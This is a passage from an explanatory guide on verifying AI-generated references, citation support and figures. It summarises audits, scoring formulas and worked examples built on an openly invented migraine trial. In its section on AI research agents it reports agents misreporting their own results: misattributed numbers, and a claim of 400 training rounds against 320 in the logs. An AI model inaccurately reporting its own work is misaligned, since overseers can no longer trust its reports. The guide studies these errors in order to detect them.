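2. Look up the identifier, if there is one, and compare the title it leads to with the title in the reference. A working DOI is not enough. Of 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references in the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, 21 led to real but unrelated articles.
3. Search a database for the title and keep the closest few records.
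4. Compare the title, authors and year of each record with the reference, and calculate a similarity score.
5. If no record scores well, search a second database.
6. Pass whatever remains to a person.

A second database is important because one alone can miss many real papers. When Rao and Callison-Burch built their test of references, they looked up 1,131 versions of papers they already knew about, using a service from the reference manager Zotero. They got a usable record for 84.4% overall but only 49.4% in medicine, where many articles are behind paywalls. A checker that used only this service would have failed to confirm about half of the medical papers. Rao and Callison-Burch also used PubMed, which covers medicine well.

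Linardon and colleagues provide a good model for the last step. They searched Google Scholar for the reference, then for its full list of authors, then for its full title. If that failed, they repeated the process in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, a catalogue of library holdings. Finally, they looked through the journal issue where the article should have been and searched the publisher's website. This takes far longer than a database query, so it makes sense to do it only for references that the program couldn't match.

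### A reference with scores

Zhao and colleagues calculate their similarity score as

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t, a, y and v measure how well the title, the authors' surnames, the year and the venue match, each from 0 to 1. The year counts as 1 if it is exact, 0.5 if it is off by one and 0 otherwise. A reference with a score of at least 0.85 exists, one below 0.60 is fabricated, and anything in between is unresolved.

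Suppose the invented trial by Marsh and Oduya appeared in 2019 under the title "Migraine Drug Side Effects: Results from 200 Adults". A model cites it with the right title and journal, but gives the authors as Marsh and Feld and the year as 2018. The title and journal each score 1. The surnames score 0.5 because one of the two is right, and the year scores 0.5 because it is off by one. The total is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.825, just under 0.85, so the program marks the reference as unresolved. A person who searches for the title will quickly find the trial and correct the details.

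Naser's score gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference needs 80 to be "confirmed" and 65 to be "probable". The two programs treat some mistakes very differently, as the table shows for four other versions of the reference. Any detail not mentioned in the first column is correct.

| Mistake in the reference | Zhao and colleagues | Naser |
|---|---|---|
| The subtitle is missing | 1.00, exists | 70, probable |
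| One of the two authors is wrong | 0.90, exists | 90, confirmed |
| Both authors are wrong | 0.80, unresolved | 80, confirmed |
| The title is an invented one, "Migraine Drugs in Daily Use" | about 0.70, unresolved | 45, hallucinated |

The scores for the missing subtitle differ because the programs compare titles differently. Naser's measure divides the number of distinct words the titles share by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined, so leaving out half the words lowers the score by 30 points. Zhao and colleagues' measure gives a full score when one title contains all the words of the other. A missing subtitle therefore doesn't lower the score, but a short invented title could also match a longer real one.

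### False alarms and false passes

In the hand check by Zhao and colleagues, 2 of the 33 references that the program had labeled fabricated were real. Of the 35 references labeled unresolved, 4 were real, 16 were fabricated, and the human checkers could not settle the other 15. An "unresolved" label therefore doesn't establish that a reference is fabricated or that it is nearly right.

Books are a likely source of false alarms. Crossref and Semantic Scholar cover journal and conference papers best, and many older books and institutional reports have no DOI. Works in other languages are also hard to match, because the reference may give a translated title while the database has the original, or may transliterate the authors' names differently. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Naser drew their validation samples by type of work or language, so a historian can't use their error rates to estimate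 how many real books such a program would flag. Where fabrications are rare, even a few false alarms per hundred references can outnumber them.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) handles some of these cases by adding a third verdict, "potential", to "real" and "hallucinated". The new verdict covers nicknames and different spellings of a foreign name, non-academic sources such as blog posts, and minor details that no public record contains. This seems better than forcing a yes or no, although somebody still has to look at those references.

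Other false alarms occur because a program extracts a reference incorrectly before searching for it. To check the references in a PDF, a program must first find where each one starts and ends and which words belong to the title. Li and colleagues report that existing tools drop entries, run authors and titles together, and sometimes make up details. References that continue in the next column or on the next page are especially hard to extract. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model compares the extracted text with an image of the reference and joins the parts. When a program flags a reference, a useful first step is to check that it extracted the reference correctly.

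False passes are harder to notice, because nobody looks at a reference that the program has accepted. In one example from the table, Naser's formula confirms a reference with a real title and two wrong authors, because the title and year alone bring the score to 80. Some researchers would call that a fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues' stricter formula still accepts one wrong author out of two. A program can avoid both errors by reporting each field separately, as the one by Li and colleagues does, so that a wrong author is visible even when the title matches perfectly.

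Zhao and colleagues checked 32 accepted references by hand and found no fabricated ones, though they could not determine whether one of the references was real. With so few cases, the rate of fabricated references that pass the check could still be as high as 9%.

A database can also contain the invented work. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so a fabricated reference in a published paper can appear as a search result. Li and colleagues mention this risk, and their own design may add to it. Their program searches in stages, from a store of earlier results to the open web, and stops as soon as it classifies a reference as real. It then adds that reference to the store, so if it accepts an invented work once, it may accept it again without a new search. A safer test is to find the work itself, or at least its page on the publisher's site.

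Asking the model again is an easy way to decide which references to check first. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a database record 88.9% of the time, while those it gave only once matched 28.6% of the time. When three or more models gave the same title, it matched 95.6% of the time. But models are most consistent on famous works, so this method will cast doubt on a little-known paper even when the reference is correct.

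Once the program has found the right record, it should copy the citation details from that record. In the 931-paper test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the models with web search got 83.6% of individual fields right, but only 50.9% of their references were correct in every field. When the models revised their references against records from Zotero or Crossref, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%. The revision made 0.8% of the correct fields wrong, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and revised in a single step.

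## Checking that the source supports the claim

A citation can point to a real work that doesn't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Minbyul Jeong describes a model that put a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy at about 91% and cited a real article, but the article was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model had named the right trial, so only the reference was wrong.

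In audits of well-known AI systems, the share of claims or citations that pass this check ranges from under 40% to over 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from how the auditors count.

### How auditors score a cited report

An auditor, whether a person or a program, splits the report into claims and decides which of them need a citation. The auditor then pairs each of those claims with its sources, fetches the sources, and judges whether they support the claim. Every step involves choices that can change the score.

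Treating each sentence as one claim is the simplest way to split a report, but a sentence may contain several facts, so some auditors have a language model extract the claims instead. The model can extract text that isn't a claim. In the first pass of *OpenBioRQ*, about 11% of the extracted "claims" were only fragments of references. The model judge had nothing to assess and marked them as unsupported, so Jeong had to redo the extraction.

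In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) counted every sentence, even those that need no source, such as "I'm happy to help", because they found that almost all the sentences models write contain information worth citing. Other auditors check only claims that have a citation, so a report could earn a perfect score by citing one safe claim and leaving the rest without sources. *ResearcherBench* (2025) avoids this by separately scoring the share of cited claims that their sources support and how much of the report has citations.

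In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had human raters judge the citations of generative search engines, which answer questions in prose with links to web pages. Human rating is expensive and hard to repeat, so most later auditors use a language model as the judge, which also makes mistakes.

Readers also need to know whether a source is adequate for their purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates this question from whether the source supports the claim. A source can support a claim exactly and still be out of date or cover the wrong population.

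### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues defined both measures precisely enough for a program to calculate them. For a report with *n* claims and *m* citations,

recall = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

precision = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

A claim's r is 1 if it has at least one citation and its sources, read together, fully support it. Otherwise r is 0. A citation's p is 1 if its claim has r = 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its source doesn't support the claim alone and the claim's other sources do support it. When r = 1, a redundant citation therefore still gets p = 1 if its source supports the claim alone.

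Suppose a short report on the invented migraine drug makes five claims with six citations. In their trial, Marsh and Oduya found side effects in 30% of patients but did not record how long the effects lasted. In a separate trial of an older drug, 15% of patients had side effects.

| Claim | Cited sources | Do they support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marsh and Oduya gave the drug to 200 adults for four weeks. | Their trial | Yes | 1 of 1 |
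| 2. Side effects were twice as common as with the older drug. | Their trial, the older drug's trial | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3. About one adult in seven has migraine. | A health survey, a clinic's home page | Yes, through the survey | 1 of 2 |
| 4. Pharmacies now sell the drug. | None | No | None given |
| 5. Most side effects ended within a week. | Their trial | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%.

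This version of precision gives a citation no credit when the claim is only partly supported. If the report did not cite the older drug's trial, claim 2's remaining citation would score 0 even though it supplies half of the evidence. Precision would fall to 2 out of 5, or 40%. A looser rule that credits any citation that helps would give 3 out of 5. The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-3.5's precision as 40% by Gao and colleagues' definition and 72% by its own.

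Gao and colleagues also measured how much worse citations get when a system adds them after writing. When they gave ChatGPT five retrieved passages with each factual question, citation recall and precision were both about 73%. When ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both scores were 27%. The answers from memory still contained almost as many of the correct facts (38%, compared with 40% for answers written with the passages).

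High scores don't guarantee a useful answer either. A system that copied the top search result and cited it would score almost perfectly on both measures, whether or not the passage answered the question.

### Working links and failing claims

Checking that a cited page is about the right subject does little to establish that it supports the claim, as Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) show in *Cited but Not Verified*. They asked 14 models with web search to write cited reports on 130 research questions. A program paired the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages.

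Each pair then went through three tests. The link test checked whether the page opened. In the relevance test, a model judge decided whether the page covered the claim's topic. In the fact check, a model judge compared the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page, and failed the claim if the page contradicted them, omitted them or left them uncertain.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Relevant | Passes fact check |
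|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
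| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Three open-source models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, often failed to produce a cited report. The other eleven models nearly always cited working pages, usually on the right topic, but between 23% and 61% of each model's claims failed the fact check. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the claims failed the fact check, even though only one of its 2,159 link checks failed.

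The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between the tests. All the rates in the first column are multiples of one thirtieth (83.3%, for example, is 25 out of 30), and several could not come from 130 questions, so each model probably answered only part of the set. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge for the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is probably real, but differences of a few percentage points may not be.

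### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is a single action such as running a search. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
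| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall of about 42% given in the abstract is in percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models were still finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models had too much material, and that the more passages a model collects, the more likely it is to attribute a fact to the wrong source.

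Some of the decline may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many claims the judge checked at each setting, but the percentages are consistent with small samples. GPT-5.4's 78.6% matches 11 claims out of 14, and Claude's 61.2% at 50 calls matches 30 out of 49. With only 14 claims, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's figure would run from 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's overall decline is still too large to dismiss as chance, but Claude's could be partly noise.

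The main experiment is also evidence against the idea that the number of calls determines accuracy. The proprietary models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in it, and GPT-5.4 passed 48% of the time, well above its scores at 100 and 150 calls in the second experiment. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction, with GPT-4's recall rising from 69% to 73% when they increased the passages from five to twenty. But twenty 100-word passages contain far less text than 150 tool calls return.

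The program's scoring method could also produce a decline. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words, and the paper doesn't state a limit for the fact check. If the same limit applied, a claim from further down a long page would fail even if it was accurate. Models that search for longer may cite more long documents and use details from deeper in them.

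The way the program pairs claims with sources may be another cause. When a passage ends with a citation, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it. The citation is often meant to cover them, but some may be the model's own conclusions or draw on a source it cited earlier. The program also checks each source separately, so it can mark a claim that combines two pages as unsupported by either. Longer research probably leads to more of these uncited sentences and more claims that combine pages.

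The claims may also get harder to get right as a model makes more tool calls. A model can report little more than what one or two pages plainly state after two calls, but with 150 it can attempt comparisons and precise figures, which give it more chances to be wrong.

These explanations can be tested. If excess material is the cause, many of the facts that failed the check should appear in other pages the model had opened. An auditor could look for them in the search records, much as Hirsch and colleagues trace errors to individual agents. If the judge's reading limit is the cause, scores should recover when it receives whole pages. To test the pairing rule, the auditor could exclude every sentence without its own citation. Onweller and colleagues report none of these checks, so their result is a good reason to check long reports carefully but doesn't establish the cause.

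### What other audits found

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much better scores in *DeepResearch Bench*. They collected reports on 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in the spring of 2025. Their citation measure, FACT, uses a model to extract each statement with its web address, merge duplicates, and judge whether the page supports the statement. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 90% for Perplexity's, with Gemini and Grok in between. Twelve models with ordinary search ranged from 39% to 94%. A task with no cited statements counts as 0%, which may explain some of the lowest scores.

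Du and colleagues compared the judge's labels with people's labels on 100 pairs. The judge's labels matched for 96% of the pairs people had marked as supported and 92% of those marked as unsupported.

The number of errors a reader will meet depends on the number of citations as well as the accuracy rate. Gemini's reports averaged 111 supported citations at 81% accuracy, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones per report. Perplexity's averaged 31 supported citations and only about three unsupported ones.

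Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, tested public search and deep research products in August 2025 with 303 questions, some on debated issues and some from experts. Their ranking is different:

| Deep research product | FACT, spring 2025 | DeepTRACE, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini | 81% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 90% | 58% |

The two audits used different questions and judges, and the products may have changed between them. Gemini's score is 50% in the DeepTRACE results table but 40% in the text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources support, from 12.5% for OpenAI's system to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The table may contain a mistake that affects these figures. For three of the systems, this share and the share of statements relevant to the question add up to exactly 100%, although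 the two measures need not do so.

In *OpenBioRQ*, three open-weight models answered biomedical questions using research databases. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real record, but about 15% of GLM-5.1's citations were invented, mostly clinical trial identifiers. A model judge then read the title and abstract of each real work and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim. The share was 41% for DeepSeek-V4, 30% for Qwen3.6 and 4% for GLM-5.1, though the GLM-5.1 figure comes from a small sample of 97 citations.

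Medical answers have similar problems. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a checking system, SourceCheckup, and tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, which yielded about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4, which judged whether the sources supported the statements, agreed with medical experts 88% of the time.

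Scoring whole answers is much stricter than scoring individual statements, because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If sources support 95% of statements and the errors are randomly distributed, about 40% of ten-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement.

Results for models released since mid-2026 are scarce and harder to interpret. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine deep research systems on 40 tasks and rated their evidence from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's system with GPT-6 scored 86, LongCat 84, Kimi K3 77, Claude Opus 5 70, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 46. These scores are not percentages of supported claims, because they also reflect source quality, depend partly on comparisons between reports, and rest on checks of selected claims only. When people compared pairs of reports for evidence, the automatic evaluator agreed with them only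 59% of the time. Some of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports FACT scores of 0.47 and 0.41 for two research frameworks on tasks from DeepResearch Bench, but doesn't specify which FACT measure this is. If it is citation accuracy, a framework using GPT-5 did far worse on this older measure than the commercial products of spring 2025.

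### Why the scores disagree

The five-claim report on the migraine drug shows how much depends on the scoring rule. If its sentences form one paragraph, the same text gets all of these scores:

| Rule | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim against all its sources together (recall) | 3 of 5 claims | 60% |
| Each citation by Gao and colleagues' definition of precision | 4 of 6 citations | 67% |
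| Each citation alone, as in FACT and DeepTRACE | 2 of 6 citations | 33% |
| Each citation alone, and also applied to uncited sentences before it, as in *Cited but Not Verified* | 2 of 7 pairs | 29% |
| Each citation alone, accepting partial support | 4 of 6 citations | 67% |
| The report as a whole | 0 of 1 report | 0% |

Claim 2 fails twice when each citation is judged alone, although its two sources together support it. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) criticises FACT for this and notes that DeepResearch Bench II replaced it with a measure of whether a report contains the relevant facts. The new measure does not assess whether citations support their claims, since a report can state the right facts and still cite the wrong pages for them.

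How partial support is counted makes an even larger difference in real data. In OpenBioRQ, 46.7% of citations partly supported the claim, so the pass rate is 37% if they fail and 84% if they pass. Reading only abstracts probably enlarges this middle group, because an abstract often confirms the topic and main result but not the detail in the claim. Reading only abstracts seems to have less effect on how many citations are judged to give no support. When Jeong had 149 citations judged again with the full text, 16.1% gave no support, compared with 15.9% in the main audit.

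Auditors also differ in how they treat pages they can't open. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude these pages, which made up about 15% of all addresses. If that share applied to OpenAI's system, counting them as failures would lower its score from 79% to 67%. Excluding them is fairer to the system, since a paywalled article may well support the claim, but readers who can't open the page can't check whether it does.

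Citation accuracy also depends on the questions and instructions a system is given. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) applies FACT to a revised set of tasks with stricter demands for evidence, and most systems' citation accuracy falls.

The 17% rate for all quotation errors is the closest human figure for audits that only pass or fail a citation. When scored with FACT, the four commercial deep research products of 2025 did about as well as human authors, with 10% to 22% of citations failing. In the fact check by Onweller and colleagues, all eleven proprietary models did worse than human authors. The scoring rules could explain much of the difference between these results, so neither is enough to establish how models compare with people.

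Someone checking a single report by hand can avoid most of these problems by judging each claim against all its sources together, reading beyond the abstract, and keeping separate counts of partly supported claims, uncited claims and pages that won't open.

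## Checking figures and qualifications

Figures need a closer check than the sentences around them, because a wrong figure usually looks as plausible as the right one. Models also seem to get figures wrong more often. For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial deep research systems write investment reports on large American companies, and a model judge checked the claims against the pages cited for them. In one style of report, those pages supported 50% to 85% of claims with a number or date, depending on the system, and 62% to 89% of other claims. Numerical claims were supported less often than other claims for all four systems in that style, and for three of the four in a second style.

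One system wrote that the UK competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024 and cited the government's page on the case. The timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November. A reader who opened the link would see that the authority, company and outcome were right, and could easily miss the wrong date.

### How figures change

In the invented migraine trial, 60 of 200 adults (30%) had side effects within four weeks. In a separate trial of an older drug, 15% did. Suppose Marsh and Oduya also estimate that 600,000 of the new drug's first two million users will have side effects. The sentences in this table are all plausible but wrong.

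| What changed | Sentence in the summary | What the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "36% of patients had side effects." | 30% |
| Unit | "Side effects were 15% more common than with the older drug." | 15 percentage points more common, which is twice as common |
| Denominator | "30% of doses caused side effects." | 30% of patients |
| Group | "30% of the women had side effects." | 30% of all 200 adults |
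| Date or period | "30% of patients had side effects in the first week." | 30% within four weeks |
| Experiment | "15% of patients on the new drug had side effects." | 15% on the older drug |
| Status | "The drug has given 600,000 people side effects." | An estimate for future users |

Searching the sources for the number would catch only the first mistake. A better check takes a few minutes per figure:

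1. Find the figure in the source and read the row label, column heading and caption, or the whole sentence if it is in the text.
2. Write out what it measures ("60 of the 200 adults who took the drug for four weeks") and compare each part with the summary.
3. Look at the neighbouring figures, in case the summary describes one group or experiment and gives the number for another.
4. Note whether the authors counted, measured, estimated or projected the figure, and keep words such as "about" and "at least".
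5. Find the date of the data, which may be years earlier than the date of publication.
6. Recalculate any percentage, ratio or growth rate from the numbers behind it.
7. Compare how certain and how general the two statements are.

Recalculating a figure is quick and often needs no knowledge of the subject. In one report that Haque and colleagues examined, the system gave revenue growth as 8% a year, but its own table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion in 2022 to $250 billion in 2029, which is nearly 10% a year. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes an AI agent that reported an effect of 48 percentage points when the underlying number was 48 episodes out of 200, or 24 points.

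### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The most detailed evidence on the sources of wrong figures comes from AI agents that run experiments and write papers about them. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems, and a model judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators tend to call such failures fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested that description by looking for the papers' numbers in the files the agents had saved.

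Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes, which left 211 real claims. For 158 of those, the number in the files matched the result the paper described. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source there. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were likely to be sound. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

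These are some of the mistakes they found:

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was compared with |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

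Even the six numbers without a source may not have been made up. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing without saving them. The judge's records also suggest careless reporting more than cheating. Checks that the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, while checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1%. In one case, an agent claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320.

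Two members of the research team labelled the numbers. They worked without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed well on the 48 numbers they both labelled (kappa 0.89). When one labeller relabelled 20 numbers, five labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The count of misattributed numbers is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files is almost useless against this kind of error. It accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately made wrong, because the files contained so many values that most wrong numbers matched one by chance.

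One paper on misattributed numbers reports an acceptance rate of 87% to 95%, depending on the sample. Its introduction applies this range to misattributed numbers, but its results section applies it to all unsupported numbers. The results section must be right, because misattributed numbers are in the files by definition, so the search should find and accept nearly all of them.

### Context and decoys

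Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker that uses no language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper, then compares the words around the number with the words attached to each entry, such as its label and file name. The score is

s = k / (√u × √c)

where k is the number of distinct words the two contexts share, u is the number of distinct words in the two together, and c is the number in the paper's context. Suppose the paper's context has nine words and an entry has four. If they share three, the two contexts contain ten distinct words and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, the score is about 0.10. The checker requires at least 0.12.

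A number can still pass by luck if the files hold many similar values with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the comparison with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

In one paper, the half-chain entropy was 0.8749. The checker's best match for this number was an entry labelled half-chain entropy, which scored 0.38 and beat all the decoys, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker rejected the number.

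Of the 85 numbers the method certified, 78 were traceable to the right result (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). Requiring a minimum score for the words raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise that share, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that were accepted from 19% to about 1%. They would matter more with an agent that actually invented results.

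The checker's main weakness is that it certifies few numbers. It certified only 23% of the real claims in papers not used to develop it. The share was higher among the labelled numbers (85 of 211, or 40%), but only because that sample over-represented numbers the checker would certify. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the number, but it isn't evidence of an error.

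Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers. The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, whereas the checker accepted only 7 unsupported numbers of any kind. On claims not used for tuning, the two together accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

### What carries over to figures from the literature

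These results concern numbers that agents produced themselves, whereas a research synthesis takes its figures from other people's papers. Nobody has shown that four in five unsupported figures in a synthesis would also be misattributed. Haque and colleagues, for example, did not separate figures that appeared elsewhere in the source from those that did not appear in it at all.

Searching for a number alone is a weak check in a paper, as it is in a result file. A medical paper may use "30%" for a share of patients, a dropout rate and a result from an earlier study. A match is good evidence only when the words around the number also agree with the claim, including the row labels and column headings in a table. A person can also use the figures in neighbouring rows as decoys. If they would fit the sentence equally well, the sentence is too vague to check.

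The program would need changes to handle papers. It reads machine-written files with consistent labels, while papers use different words for the same thing. It also ignores whole numbers and figures with only one significant digit, so it would skip "42 patients" and "one in six".

Nguyen and Bagci propose a second way to check an agent's own results. For every number it writes, the agent must add a short piece of code that calculates the number from the raw data. A program reruns the code and compares the result with the text. In a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, two model auditors agreed on 13 errors. Rerunning the code caught 12 of them, while looking for stored values caught one. Each method also flagged about one in eight correct numbers.

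A synthesis writer usually lacks the raw data to rerun an analysis, but can record the table, row and column behind each figure while the source is open. A checker can then compare the figure with one cell instead of searching the whole paper. The recorded cell can still hold a related quantity instead of the one the summary describes. One of the agents that Nguyen and Bagci studied reported 14 series, and its code did produce 14, but two were variants of others, so the correct count was 12.

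They also planted errors in 24 papers to find out when such a check works. When the agent could choose whether to run it, about three errors per paper remained, the same as with no check. When the program ran automatically after each edit and reported the mismatches, no errors remained. Later experiments with two other models gave different results for the optional check, but the automatic one again left no errors. Building the check into the writing process seems safer than asking for it in the instructions.

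### Three retold figures

People also change what a figure measures when they repeat it. Jergas and Baethge calculated in 2015 that 25.4% of references had quotation errors. Pavlović and Milić write in *Citiranje biomedicinske literature* that a recent meta-analysis found citation errors in 25.4% of published scientific papers. The percentages match to the decimal, so they almost certainly refer to the same result.

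At 25.4 errors per 100 references, an article with 50 references would have about 13 errors, but in the retold version, three quarters of papers have none. The retold version also extends beyond medical journals, the only ones Jergas and Baethge studied. Many readers would take "citation errors" to include bibliographic errors, which Jergas and Baethge left out.

The original abstract makes the mistake easy because it gives "quotation error rates" without stating that the denominator is references. Readers have to open the article to find that out. The article's discussion also switches from problems in a fourth of all references to an error in "every fifth quotation", although most of the studies counted errors per reference.

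A smaller change appears in *Journal Watch*, a column in the journal of the European Medical Writers Association. Jergas and Baethge found that secondary citations made up less than one sixth of quotation problems, but the column gives the figure as "about one sixth". The researchers' totals with and without secondary citations show a share of about 15%, so the new wording does no harm. The same change could matter a great deal if the figure were an upper limit on a treatment's risk.

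The third figure comes from an audit of biomedical papers for fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that fabricated citations rose 12-fold in two years, and that the share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. The rise in the share of papers is about 10-fold (2,828 / 277).

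Both figures can be right if they measure different things. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives totals of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, so some papers had more than one. If the 12-fold rise is in references and the other rates are for papers, the figures agree as long as the average affected paper had about 18% more fabricated references in 2026 than in 2023. This is the most likely explanation, but a writer who puts "12-fold" beside the two rates should state what each measures.

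The period has also changed. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, writes that the rate of fabricated references in 2025 was more than 12 times the 2023 rate. But 1 in 458 papers was affected in 2025, only about six times the 2023 share. The rate could have risen 12-fold by then only if the average number of fabricated references per affected paper had nearly doubled. The 12-fold figure fits early 2026 much better.

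The total of 4,046 may be an estimate, although it looks like an exact count. CIDRAP gives the precision of the automated verification system as 91%. If this means that 9% of the references it flagged were real, and nobody removed them afterwards, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms.

### Lost qualifications

A summary can keep every figure and still overstate a finding by dropping a "may" or a "suggests". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a chest X-ray report that listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the radiologist saw. A model asked to paraphrase that sentence from the report presented the disease as the cause.

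Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. A model judge compared each rewrite with its original, with neither labeled, to determine whether one expressed more certainty. The table shows how often the certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
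| GPT-5.4-nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most of the models made statements more certain at least 1.5 times as often as they made them less certain. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, which was roughly balanced on science, and Llama, which was balanced on science and more often lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences. News style explains part of the high rates in the second column, since journalists write "discovered" where scientists write "found evidence of". But the same judge found a change in only 24% of human-written news sentences about these findings. Belem and colleagues warn that this comparison is uncontrolled, because the journalists may have had other information and other aims.

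These percentages include slight changes, which readers often disagree about. When 129 people rated 240 pairs of texts, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa. The judge matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable measure of the general tendency, but its verdict on any single sentence is much less reliable.

Larger models are not reliably better at preserving the certainty of findings. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of them, compared with 75% for the much smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version.

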